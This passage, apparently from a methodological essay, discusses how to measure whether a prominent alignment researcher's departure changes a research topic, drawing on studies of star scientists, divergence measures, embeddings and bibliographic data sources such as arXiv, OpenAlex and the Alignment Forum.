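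The paper also attributes about two-thirds of the institutional effect to the presence of star researchers, but this estimate has changed between drafts. *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery*, a draft from November 2024, put it at 20% to 25%. The July 2025 version already put it at about two-thirds, but noted that this includes everything that comes with a star, such as laboratories and students. That version also found larger effects for moves to more productive institutions than for moves to less productive ones, a result the latest version no longer reports. I have much more confidence in the general finding that institutions matter than in the exact share due to stars.

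### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

The best-known evidence on dismissal comes from the economist Fabian Waldinger, who studied scientists the Nazi government dismissed from German universities. It dismissed them because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome, so the timing had little to do with how well their research was going or with the prospects of their departments. Many of them emigrated and continued their research, so their dismissal was partly a relocation for the field, even though the German departments lost them completely.

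Waldinger's 2012 study of dismissals found no harm to the output of colleagues who remained in the same departments, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) in *How stars matter*. They suggest that teamwork mattered less in science at the time of those dismissals, which might explain why more recent studies of deaths found otherwise. McHale, Harold and colleagues, in *Stars as catalysts* (2023), report that an earlier Waldinger paper did find harm to PhD students.

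A third paper, from 2016, found that dismissing star scientists greatly reduced their departments' output, because the departments could no longer recruit other successful scientists. These findings are compatible, since established colleagues could carry on with their own work even though students lost their teachers and the department got worse as weaker people filled the vacancies.

In an alignment team, too, the researchers who remain might publish normally for a year or two while the best candidates apply elsewhere. A study of only the existing staff would miss this, so investigators should also record who joins after the exit and what they worked on before.

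### What happens where a star arrives

The main effect at the destination is also on recruitment. Agrawal and colleagues studied the arrival of stars at 140 departments of evolutionary biology between 1980 and 2008. They compared departments that hired a star with those that did not, before and after the arrival. Output per scientist rose by 46%, and the average quality of later recruits, measured by their earlier publications, rose by 64%.

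The scientists already in the department did not produce more on average after the star arrived. Those who worked on subjects related to the star's produced more, while those on unrelated subjects produced less, perhaps because resources moved to the star's area. A department's research can therefore change direction even when its existing members write as many papers in total as before.

In *Why Stars Matter*, a 2014 working paper by the same authors covering 255 departments, the quality of recruits rose by 434% in areas related to the star's and by 48% in unrelated ones. The 434% figure is hard to take literally, but a larger rise in related areas is plausible, because scientists in the star's area had a particular reason to want to join.

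Agrawal and colleagues interpret most of the gain as a loss to other departments, where the recruits would otherwise have worked. As in the invented example, these gains and losses would largely cancel, and the field total may hardly change. Agrawal and colleagues also consider whether the star caused the gain, since a star may choose a department that is already improving or has just received a large donation. They found no upward trend before the arrivals, which makes the first possibility less likely. Controls for changes in other departments at the same university partly address the second.

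McHale and colleagues found a smaller effect in Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand. They followed 457 departments, 81 of which received their first star between 1997 and 2017. Four years after the star arrived, these departments' output was 12% to 25% higher, depending on the model, excluding the star's own papers. They also matched 8,365 scientists who were already at these departments with similar scientists at departments that had not recruited a star. Output rose by about 5% for the scientists whose departments had recruited a star, and by considerably more for those who wrote papers with the star.

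The 5% estimate is probably more reliable. A university might hire a star as part of a larger investment that would have raised the department's output anyway, but it is less likely to time the hire around the prospects of one particular colleague. The difference between the department and its existing members may be due partly to better recruitment and partly to such investments.

For alignment, this suggests that a company that hires a prominent researcher could soon have a much larger programme on that researcher's topic. This would be real growth in the field if the new staff came from other parts of machine learning, but mostly a relocation of existing researchers if they came from other alignment teams.

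### How people move between topics

The studies above follow people and departments. None shows whether outsiders enter a topic after a star changes employer, so the deterrence explanation's prediction remains untested. The closest evidence on movement between topics comes from a case in which many people arrived at once.

According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*, nearly 10% of Soviet mathematicians left the country after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many went to the United States. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians responded by moving away from the fields that had received many Soviet émigrés. They use "cognitive mobility" to mean moving from one set of research questions to another, which a person can do without changing jobs.

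Borjas and Doran conclude that diminishing returns outweighed what the Americans could have learned from the newcomers. In their account, as more people worked on the same questions, each additional person had less to gain from them.

This result and the gains for related colleagues in evolutionary biology come from different comparisons, so they may not conflict. The biologists had a star in their own department, whom they could talk to and write with. Most American mathematicians in an affected field would have met the new arrivals mainly as competitors for results, journal space and jobs. A star may well help people nearby while discouraging people elsewhere who work on the same questions.

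If crowding drives people out of a topic, an exit should make room for others, which is consistent with the arrival of outsiders after deaths. The comparison is limited because one departure frees much less space than a wave of émigrés takes up, and people may enter a topic more slowly than they leave it. A star who changes employer but keeps the same topic frees no space, so crowding and deterrence both predict no rise in outsiders' papers on the topic after such a move.

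### Who counts as a star

These studies define prominence quite differently. In *Where Discovery Happens*, a star is anyone in the top 5% of their own institution by output, so even a weak institution has stars. McHale and colleagues took the top 5% in each subject by cumulative citations, but only among scientists in the three countries they studied. Zucker and Darby, in *Movement of Star Scientists and Engineers and High-Tech Firm Entry*, used an existing list of highly cited researchers, which gave them 5,401 stars. An advantage of using an outside list is that investigators can't adjust it to suit their results.

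None of these rules would work well for alignment on its own. A researcher may have most of their influence through posts on the Alignment Forum, which ordinary citation counts can miss. Someone else may lead a team and choose its projects without writing much, or may publish a research agenda that other groups then follow for years. A reasonable rule would accept several kinds of prominence, as the study of deaths did. For example, a researcher could count as a star on a topic if they met any one of these conditions at the end of the year before the exit:

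- They were in the top 5% of authors on the topic by citations to their papers.
- They were in the top 5% by the number of other authors who had linked to their forum posts on it.
- They had led a team of at least eight people on the topic for a year or more.
- They had written an agenda that at least three other groups named as a basis for their work.

The numbers are illustrations, and someone who knows the field might choose better ones, but setting them before looking at what happened to the topics matters more. Suppose 20 team leaders leave over several years and none of the exits has any effect. By chance, output falls by 30% on five of their topics, rises by 30% on another five and stays the same on the other ten. If the investigator then decides that the five leaders whose topics shrank were the important ones, he or she will report an effect of −30%, although the average change across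 all 20 topics is zero.

This could easily happen without any dishonesty. People remember the departures that seemed to change something, and a resignation can itself make a researcher famous. Interviews and citations from after the exit therefore shouldn't count as evidence of prominence. Even careful studies can make a small version of this mistake. McHale and colleagues measured a paper's quality by its citations up to the end of their data, so a scientist's star status could partly reflect attention that came after the move.

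The same rule has to apply to the stars of the control topics. The investigator should also report results separately for each condition, because a team leader and a popular forum writer may affect a topic differently.

### Three hard cases

A leader who publishes little would not count as a star under a rule based on citations, even if they chose every project the team worked on. The condition on team leadership fixes this, but most of the team may never have written a paper with the leader, so they would count as non-collaborators. If they continued the leader's programme after the exit, their papers could look like renewal by other people. Staff who joined the team after the exit might count as outsiders. The investigator should therefore keep the definition of a collaborator but report members of the leader's team, old and new, as a separate group.

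When a leader who wrote few papers leaves, the effect would probably come through money, hiring and the choice of projects. The topic loses little output directly, so any change may take longer to appear than it would after an active author leaves.

When a team moves together, its old employer may lose the whole topic in a month while the field loses nothing, because the same people continue the same work with the same leader. Everyone involved has left the organisation but not the field, so outsiders should still be deterred from entering the topic. The move should count as one event, even if several of the people who moved were stars, because their later papers all depend on the same decision.

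No comparison of this kind can separate the effect of losing the star from that of losing everyone else who left. Sharoni's results don't help, because she excluded people who had worked with more than one mover. Agrawal and colleagues mention a study of security analysts in which stars performed worse after changing employers, but the drop was smaller when former team members came too. A group move may therefore preserve more of the work than a star's move alone, although analysts at investment firms are very different from alignment researchers.

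The third case is a researcher who leaves for government. The kind of exit depends on what work they do there and whether they can publish it. A researcher who joins the UK AI Security Institute to continue publishing on the same topic has left an organisation but not the field. One who takes a job writing regulations has left the research field, though they may gain more control over its funding and priorities than before. Someone who continues the same research but can no longer publish it has left public research.

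It is better to classify an exit by the duties that the researcher or the new employer announced at the time than by what the researcher published over the next few years. Classifying by publications would use the outcome to define the event, and a researcher might publish nothing because the new job forbids it or because the project failed. If no one announced the duties, the investigator can mark the exit as unclear and check whether the results change without it.

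Researchers who leave may also come back. McHale and colleagues counted a star's arrival only if the star kept publishing from the new department for at least four years, or until the data ended for the latest arrivals. An alignment study might need a shorter period because the field moves faster, but it would still have to deal with temporary exits. Six months in government may have little effect on a researcher's old topic, and nobody can be sure when someone leaves how long they will be away.

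## What counts as a change of research direction

After a prominent researcher leaves, work on their topic may shrink in volume, become a smaller share of alignment research, pass to different people or start to draw on different ideas. Each of these changes can happen without the others, so each needs its own measure, although people often treat them as one thing.

### Four changes and how to measure them

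The invented topic below lost its star halfway through a four-year period.

| What may change | Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of work | Papers on the topic | 40 | 60 |
| Place in the field | Share of the field's papers | 10% (40 of 400) | 7.5% (60 of 800) |
| People | Fraction of the topic's papers by outsiders | 30% (12 of 40) | 50% (30 of 60) |
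| Ideas | Fraction of references to earlier papers on the topic | 60% | 45% |

These figures could support a claim that the topic grew or that it declined. The number of papers on it rose by half, but its share of the field fell by a quarter. Nearly all the growth came from outsiders, whose papers rose from 12 to 30 while everyone else's rose from 28 to 30. Authors also relied less on earlier work on the topic.

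In the study of deaths in biomedicine, the main change was in the sources that outsiders cited, and a count of papers by topic would have missed it.

Investigators can measure the fraction of papers by outsiders more fairly if they classify authors at the start of each period. For an exit in mid-2024, they would classify the authors of papers from 2022 to 2024 by what those authors had published in the five years up to mid-2022, and the authors of later papers by the five years up to mid-2024. If they instead classified everyone by what they had published before the exit, anyone who wrote several papers on the topic in the earlier period would be an insider by definition, so almost nobody in that period would count as an outsider. The fraction would then rise after every exit, even a made-up one.

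The investigator also needs a rule for papers written by both insiders and outsiders. If a paper has nine insiders and one outsider, the investigator could count it as a tenth of an outsider's paper or classify it by its lead author. Both rules are defensible, but they could give quite different results for company papers with long author lists.

The fraction of references to earlier work on the topic can also fall because the field has grown and there is more to cite elsewhere, even if nobody has rejected the topic's own literature. Comparing it with the same fraction for a control topic removes this problem if both topics have the same amount of new outside work to cite.

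### Counts, shares and the growth of the field

In the invented example, the topic's count rose while its share fell because the rest of the field grew from 360 papers to 740. If the topic would otherwise have kept pace with the whole field, it would have reached 80 papers, so the exit reduced its output by 20. But the field may have doubled because a new product brought hundreds of people into some other topic. In that case, there was little reason to expect 80 papers, and the exit may have had no effect.

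Shares must also sum to one, so growth in one topic can lower the shares of others even if their output is unchanged. Suppose a field has 50 papers on topic A, 30 on topic B and 20 on topic C. Topic C then grows to 120 papers while A and B stay the same. A's share falls from 50% to 25% and B's from 30% to 15%. If a prominent researcher had left topic A that year, someone looking only at shares might wrongly conclude that the departure had halved work on the topic.

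Difference-in-differences avoids part of this problem if the investigator divides the treated topic's growth ratio by the control topic's instead of subtracting one change from the other. Suppose the treated topic goes from 40 papers to 60 and the control topic from 40 to 70, while the field goes from 400 to 800. With counts, the estimate is 1.50/1.75, a fall of about 14% relative to the control. With shares, it is 0.75/0.875, which gives the same result because the size of the field cancels out.

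Subtracting the change in a control topic's share of papers from the change in a treated topic's share can exaggerate the effect of an exit. If a field has only two topics of 50 papers each, and the treated topic doubles after an exit while the control topic stays the same, the treated share rises from 50% to 67% and the control share falls from 50% to 33%. The estimated effect is then 33 percentage points, twice the treated topic's gain in share. The error is small for small topics, but some alignment topics make up a third of the field.

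### How fast alignment research has grown

At the conferences that Silva studied, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 34 to 1,282, and their share of all accepted papers rose about 13-fold. The number grew from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, so any study that compares the years before and after a 2024 departure has to account for especially steep growth.

According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The number of papers on a topic could therefore have grown tenfold over that decade without the topic's share of AI research increasing.

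Silva's figures come from titles and abstracts, which a language model sorted in two stages. It first assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and kept borderline papers in the first two groups. It then reread the 3,172 possible safety papers with more detailed instructions and confirmed 2,182 that had safety as their main goal or as one of several equal goals. A language model from another developer agreed with it on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second. The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because most papers passed the second stage and the models would often have agreed by chance.

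The totals depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classed general robustness work as reliability. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition for their study of links between safety and ethics researchers. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety, and only 27% of those met the narrower definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review that also includes a lot of work on robustness and safe reinforcement learning, likewise finds increasing growth since 2016, so the finding of growth does not depend on the narrower definition. The totals also leave out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much alignment research appears.

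Within safety, a topic's paper count and its share of papers can give opposite impressions. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, accounted for 6 of 34 safety papers in 2020 and about 8 of 1,282 in 2025. Theorists were publishing about as much at these conferences as before, but the number of other safety papers grew. The topic's share therefore fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva describes it as having almost disappeared. If a well-known theorist had left in the meantime, the fall in share would have made the departure look very damaging.

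Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5%, even though the number of interpretability papers rose from about 19 to about 417. Its share of all accepted AI papers rose from roughly 0.3% to 2.1%. Whether interpretability gained or lost ground depends on which field it is compared with, so a study of departures should name that field in advance. The 2020 shares are shaky because there were so few papers.

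Growth also affects the measures of people and ideas. When a field grows 38-fold in five years, most of its authors must be fairly new to it, so outsiders will probably write a rising fraction of papers on almost every topic. This rise would look like renewal in any topic that had lost a prominent researcher, so these measures need a control topic too.

### How different are two mixtures of topics?

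So far, the measures have followed one topic at a time. To measure how far a whole group or field has changed direction, we need to compare its full division among topics in two periods. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does this with a single number. If $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$ before the exit, $q_i$ its share afterwards and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

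The result is in bits and lies between 0 and 1. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains what it means. Suppose we toss a coin to pick one of the two periods, then draw a random paper from it. The divergence is how much the paper's topic reduces our uncertainty about which period it came from. It is 0 if the two mixtures are identical, and 1 if they have no topic in common, since any paper's topic would then identify its period.

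For example, suppose a team's papers are divided among three topics in the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) before an exit and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) afterwards. The average is (0.45, 0.3, 0.25). The calculation is:

- **Before against the average:** 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.45) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.25) = 0.0116
- **After against the average:** 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.45) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.25) = 0.0109
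- **Divergence:** the mean of these, or about 0.011 bits

This is a small shift. Someone who knew a paper's topic could guess its period correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the topic.

The divergence is also too small to distinguish from chance in a topic of ordinary size. If the team wrote 40 papers in each period, the shares correspond to 20, 12 and 8 papers before the exit and 16, 12 and 12 afterwards. A team whose interests hadn't changed could easily produce these numbers. Because the divergence can't be negative, random variation can only push it above zero. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) uses the term "bias" for the average divergence between two samples from the same distribution.

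Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, worked out how large this bias is. They wanted to help banks tell when the data behind a credit model have changed, but the mathematics is the same. For $K$ topics, with $n$ papers before and $n'$ after, the average divergence due to chance, in bits, is approximately

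$$\frac{K-1}{8\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right), \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{K-1}{4n\ln 2} \text{ when } n = n'$$

With three topics and 40 papers in each period, chance alone produces an average divergence of 2/(160 × 0.693), or about 0.018 bits. The observed divergence is smaller, at 0.011 bits. According to the distribution that Karasan and Hekimoğlu derive, a team whose interests had not changed would show a divergence at least that large more than half the time. The divergence would have to reach about 0.054 bits to be significant at the usual 5% level.

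With the same distribution, the test would need roughly 310 papers from a team in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of this size. Few alignment teams publish that much in two years, so for a single team the test can only detect large changes.

Dividing the papers more finely makes the problem worse. With Silva's 19 safety topics and 40 papers per period, the formula gives about 0.16 bits from chance alone. That number is also unreliable, because each topic would have only about two expected papers on average, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five in every category. They also recommend at least 400 observations in each sample for the formula, although the Jensen–Shannon version still behaved well in their simulations with 200.

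For smaller samples they suggest a permutation test, which is easy to carry out. The investigator pools all 80 papers, deals them at random into two piles of 40 and calculates the divergence between the piles, then repeats this several thousand times and checks how often the random piles differ by at least as much as the real periods do.

Even this test treats the papers as independent, which they often aren't. If one project leads to four papers, a single decision can change the topic of all four, so the test underestimates the noise. Errors in sorting the papers by topic add more. Silva's two language models agreed on the broad topic of a safety paper about 85% of the time. At that rate, they would disagree on about six papers in a set of 40, more than the four that changed topic in the example.

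The field as a whole has changed far more than this. If we combine Silva's categories into four, understanding models fell from about 56% of papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, attacking or constraining models rose from about 18% to 60%, agent foundations fell from about 18% to 1%, and everything else fell from about 9% to 7%. The divergence between the two years is about 0.18 bits, compared with about 0.016 expected from chance. The chance estimate is rough because 2020 had only 34 papers, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

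A significant divergence after an exit would therefore be weak evidence that the exit caused it, because many teams probably changed their mixture of topics over those years whether or not anyone left. A better test is whether the team that lost a prominent researcher changed more than similar teams that did not. The teams need similar numbers of papers, because a team with fewer papers will seem to change more by chance. Divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change. Two teams could each shift by 0.05 bits, one towards theory and the other away from it, so the investigator has to report each topic's share as well.

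### Changes of direction by individual physicists

Researchers have used related measures to study individual careers. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, studied 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. These papers carry subject codes, which Yu and colleagues grouped into 67 topics. For each physicist, they averaged the topics of the first eight papers and of the last eight, and calculated

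$$J = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot g_f}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert}$$

where $g_i$ and $g_f$ are the early and late lists of topic shares. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no topic in common. So $J$ is 0 for someone who kept the same mixture and 1 for someone who changed topics completely. For the team in the earlier example, $J$ would be about 0.03.

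Physicists who had changed direction more were more likely to have increased their citations per paper. Yu and colleagues grouped physicists by how far each had moved and found a correlation of 0.78 between the size of the move and the fraction of people whose citations per paper rose. Because this correlation is between group averages, it is weak evidence of how well one person's move predicts that person's citations. The pattern remained after they allowed for some topics attracting more citations than others. After accounting for the total number of papers each person had written, they found no relation between changing direction and how fast people published.

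Their paper's $J$ does not measure how often a researcher switches topics or how diverse their work is. A physicist who writes eight papers on topic A and then eight on topic B has a $J$ of 1 after only one switch, while someone who alternates between A and B for 16 papers has a $J$ of 0 despite switching every time. The first physicist was equally specialised in both halves, so $J$ can be high without any change in diversity. A team that dropped two of its five topics after an exit would become less diverse, but its $J$ could be small if those topics had accounted for few papers.

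Eight papers is a small sample, so $J$ is noisy, as the divergence is. Suppose a physicist always divides their time equally between A and B, but by luck five of the first eight papers are on A and five of the last eight are on B. $J$ is then about 0.12 even though nothing has changed. Yu and colleagues got similar results using seven or nine papers instead of eight, which gives some support to the average across thousands of people but doesn't make a conclusion about one person reliable.

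The paper acknowledges that its sample includes only people who published at least 16 papers. Someone who moved to a new area and failed there would usually not have reached that number. The findings therefore describe successful moves and don't show what would happen to a typical researcher who had to find a new subject after their team broke up.

### Machine-learning researchers during the rise of deep learning

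Most alignment papers have no subject codes like those in physics, but text embeddings can partly replace them. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An investigator can average the embeddings of a topic's papers from before a researcher's exit, do the same for those from after it, and measure the distance between the two averages.

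In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) used embeddings to study how researchers reacted to deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks that took over the field after 2012. They followed 5,359 people who published at least once between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. For each year up to 2022, they compared each person's new papers at these conferences with all of their earlier ones. They called the similarity "persistence" and scored it from 0 to 100.

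A small set of papers usually looks less similar to a large set than to another small one, even if the subject is the same. Bao and colleagues therefore took a random sample from the larger set to match the size of the smaller one, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. An alignment study would need a similar correction, because a growing field usually has more papers after a researcher leaves than before, and an uncorrected comparison could show a change of direction where there was none.

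After 2013, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more but had less impact. Those with persistence scores ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, and their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. The gap in impact was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew afterward. Two other measures of persistence, including one based on topic shares instead of embeddings, gave similar results.

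These are associations, and Bao and colleagues say that none of their methods identifies a causal effect. When they matched 926 persistent researchers with less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013, the persistent group still published more. Its citation rank was only about one percentile point lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. I therefore put more weight on the output result than on the impact result.

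Both studies found that moving is associated with higher impact, but their findings on output differ. This may be partly because Bao and colleagues counted papers at only two conferences. A researcher who moved into deep learning might have started sending papers to ICLR, a conference founded for that subject in 2013. Bao and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they included ICLR papers, but researchers could also have started publishing at other venues.

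People who stop publishing are a more serious problem, because they have no new papers to compare with the old ones. The number of people with measurable papers fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of this fall was inevitable because nobody could join the sample after 2012, but many people did leave these conferences. Bao and colleagues dealt with this in several ways:

- They checked who left. People with few papers, low citations and short careers were the most likely to leave, while persistence before 2013 made no clear difference.
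- They put the leavers back into the data on the assumption that each would have continued at their own earlier level. The link between persistence and lower impact became slightly stronger.
- They put the leavers back with an impact of zero, and the link disappeared.
- They tried to find 40 of the leavers on a preprint server, but two-thirds of the searches returned at least three different people with matching names, so they gave up.

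Bao and colleagues consider an impact of zero implausible because other researchers kept citing the leavers' earlier papers. That seems right for machine learning. In alignment, the equivalent assumption is about direction, and extreme cases are harder to rule out. Someone who stops publishing after a team breaks up may be doing the same work in secret, or may have left research.

A collaborator who stops publishing correctly adds zero to a count of papers on a topic, but is left out of an average measure of research direction, which then describes only those who still publish. Suppose a team of ten loses its leader, six members stop publishing and the other four continue as before. The average embedding of the team's papers might barely move, and the investigator would conclude that the team had kept its direction. It would be better to report how many people stopped publishing alongside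 the measure of direction, and to try several assumptions about what they are doing now.

Bao and colleagues also point out that newcomers may find opportunities in a topic even if no one leaves. If established researchers keep using older methods, their expertise can lose value while others move ahead. If this happens at about the time a topic's star leaves, outsiders would write more of the papers and cite newer sources, and an analyst would wrongly attribute these shifts to the departure rather than to the change in methods. A control topic helps only if the new method reached it at a similar time.

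### Three hard cases

Renaming a topic can look like a change of research direction. Suppose researchers wrote 40 papers under an old name before a prominent researcher left, then 15 under the old name and 45 under a new one. A keyword search for the old name would show a 63% fall, even though work on the topic had grown by half. Keywords can also match unrelated work, and Silva avoided them because "alignment" can refer to lining up images as well as to human values. Sorting papers by the meaning of their abstracts is safer, but a language model doing the sorting may still classify a renamed topic as new.

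A topic's authors and their references are better evidence of a change in direction than its name. If the same people cite the same earlier work, the topic has probably only been renamed. The investigator can also replace the old and new names with a neutral word in every abstract and recalculate the embeddings. If most of the movement disappears, it came from the label. Sometimes a new name comes with a somewhat different goal, and then I think it is more honest to publish results both with the topics merged and with them separate.

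A topic can be absorbed into routine product work. If a method becomes so useful that companies apply it to every model, staff may stop writing papers about it, so the count falls even though more people are doing the work than ever. If a prominent researcher left around the same time, the topic would appear to have collapsed because they left. None of the four measures can detect unpublished work. One sign of absorption is that papers on other subjects continue to cite the method, or cite it more often, while few papers are about it.

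Product work can also raise the count. Silva reports that papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment training and safeguards grew with the deployment of chat models. Some of that work probably serves the same purpose as earlier alignment research, and some mainly makes products more reliable. In the second stage, Silva tried to separate these by having the two language models label how central safety was to each paper, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was lowest on this label. An investigator could have people read a sample from each topic and check whether the purpose had changed.

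Published measures can disagree about whether a researcher who applies a new method to an old topic has changed direction. If a physicist takes up a new technique but the subject codes stay the same, $J$ is zero. In the study of machine-learning researchers, someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had previously studied in another way would count as having moved. Neither result is a mistake, because $J$ measures the question, while the machine-learning study measures the question and the method together.

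For studying the effects of a prominent researcher's departure, research direction includes methods and sources of ideas as well as topics. A team that studies the same question with a new method has changed direction, though less than one that has also changed its question. Investigators can label each paper by question and by method, then calculate a separate divergence between the earlier and later papers for each set of labels. Suppose a team studied deception by models through theoretical arguments before its leader left, and through experiments afterwards. The divergence would be close to zero for questions and close to one for methods. A single embedding distance would combine the two, so readers couldn't tell whether the team had abandoned the leader's problem or found another way to work on it.

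## Where the data would come from and what they miss

To test whether a departure changed research on a topic, an investigator needs to know who worked on it before and after, when they did the work, who employed and funded them, and whose ideas they used. No public source covers all of this, and the gaps are largest for work inside AI companies.

### Papers and preprints

arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, is the obvious place to start. Its records contain titles, abstracts, authors' names, subject categories and the date of every version, and anyone can download them in bulk. The date of the first version is usually the best public evidence of when a paper was finished, so arXiv is good for counting papers and for timing changes.

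arXiv has no category for alignment, so the investigator has to search for the papers, and the results depend heavily on the search terms. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field from 2026 based on one person's dataset, first searched for interpretability papers with the bare word "interpretability". This matched a great deal of general machine learning, and dropping it cut the count severalfold. The narrower search still found 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. A combined search for all safety topics, which counted each paper once, found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025.

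Conference proceedings are cleaner, but they can contain almost nothing on some topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted by three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2019 and mid-2026. The model labelled 2,328 as safety papers, but only nine of these were about AI control, although several of the field's main groups work on it. About one paper a year is too few to measure what happened after a control researcher left.

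arXiv's own records usually don't include authors' employers. COMET, a project that improves open research metadata, has trained a language model to extract affiliations from the papers, and has published the results for all of arXiv up to December 2025. This should make it much easier to count preprints at the organisation a star left and the one the star joined. But an author who changes jobs in June and posts a paper in August may list the new employer, even if all the work took place at the old one.

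### Citation databases

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free databases that link papers to their authors and references. They support the measures of people and ideas because they show whether an author had published on a topic before and whether a new paper cites the topic's earlier literature. They can also fill gaps in other sources. For example, Roytburg and Miller used both databases, along with the peer-review site OpenReview, to find abstracts for 97.7% of the papers from seven of their conferences.

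Affiliations are less reliable. In *bad data quality for affiliations* (2025), a discussion among OpenAlex users, Euan Adie estimated from test sets that around 80% of articles had correct affiliations. Most of the rest had none. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) also found affiliations missing when it looked up the references of 17,783 papers, and searched by hand for some of the missing institutions.

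The share of missing data changes over time, which makes it a bigger problem than if the share stayed constant. Najko Jahn notes that users reported a fall in affiliation coverage after OpenAlex released a rebuilt version, Walden, in November 2025. In *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, Jahn found that only around 6% of articles published in 2025 by Elsevier, a large journal publisher, had affiliations in Walden. Few alignment papers appear in Elsevier journals, but the same kind of error could easily look like the effect of a researcher leaving. Suppose a company publishes 50 papers on a topic every year, and the database's coverage of affiliations falls from 80% to 60%. The investigator would find 40 papers one year and 30 the next, a 25% drop, even though the company's output hadn't changed. Using a single download for all years doesn't solve this, because coverage within it can differ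 by year of publication.

Errors about authors' identities cause as much trouble. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* advises researchers to check whether other people's papers have ended up in their profiles. If the database merges two people with the same name, a newcomer can acquire a long record on the topic and stop counting as an outsider. An established researcher can be counted as an outsider if the database splits their record in two or lacks some of their papers. Chiaki, another OpenAlex user, reported that the missing arXiv records were concentrated between 2007 and 2021. Most alignment topics have few enough authors that an investigator could check them all by hand.

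The data may miss outsiders in other countries entirely. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found Chinese-affiliated authors on 12% of AI safety articles, but its data exclude articles published only in Chinese.

### Forum posts, links and votes

*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. The forum shares its software and posts with LessWrong, a larger discussion site. Anyone can download posts, comments, links and vote totals from either site through a public interface, but an investigator who combines data from both sites has to remove the duplicates.

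The Alignment Forum matters most for theoretical work. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 forum posts. They turned each text into an embedding with SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, then used k-means to group the embeddings into five clusters of similar texts. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A study of arXiv alone would therefore miss much of what a prominent theorist's colleagues wrote.

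This mapping is now mainly of historical interest because the field has grown so much since 2022. The team also chose the number of clusters, and the published cluster sizes add up to 3,201 instead of 2,845, so anyone who reuses the data should recount them. The forum version, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, describes the team's surprise at finding fewer arXiv papers in recent years, an apparent drop that occurred because their collection had missed papers. If a well-known researcher had left just before it, the drop would have looked like convincing evidence that the departure had an effect.

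Work on a topic can also move between platforms. Suppose a topic has 30 forum posts and 10 arXiv papers in the two years before an exit, and 15 posts and 25 papers in the two years after. Counting only forum posts gives a 50% fall and counting only arXiv papers gives a 150% rise, although the total is 40 in both periods. Adding the two counts is crude, because a post can be a quick thought or the product of six months' work, but it is better than relying on either one.

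Links between posts work roughly like citations, and each has a date. Votes are less useful for studying exits. Readers can vote on a post years after it appeared, so today's total may include votes prompted by the author's resignation. Scores also tend to rise as a site gains readers.

### Coauthorship networks

An investigator can build a coauthorship network from any list of papers by linking people who wrote together. The network identifies a star's collaborators and shows whether they regrouped after the star left. The largest such network for this field is Roytburg and Miller's, from December 2025. They began with 102,329 conference papers, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, which they used in their simulation of departures. They scored each paper by the fraction of its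 matched keywords that concerned safety, then scored each author the same way.

The 4,564 people in the network are about 22% of these authors, because Roytburg and Miller left out anyone with only one paper. They argue that the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyse, and that the results would mostly reflect how many one-paper authors each community had. That is reasonable for a study of how two communities connect, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of exits, because an outsider who has just entered a topic will often have only one paper on it. Recent arrivals have also had less time to write a second paper, so the filter removes more people towards the end of the data, and entry would seem to decline even if it were steady.

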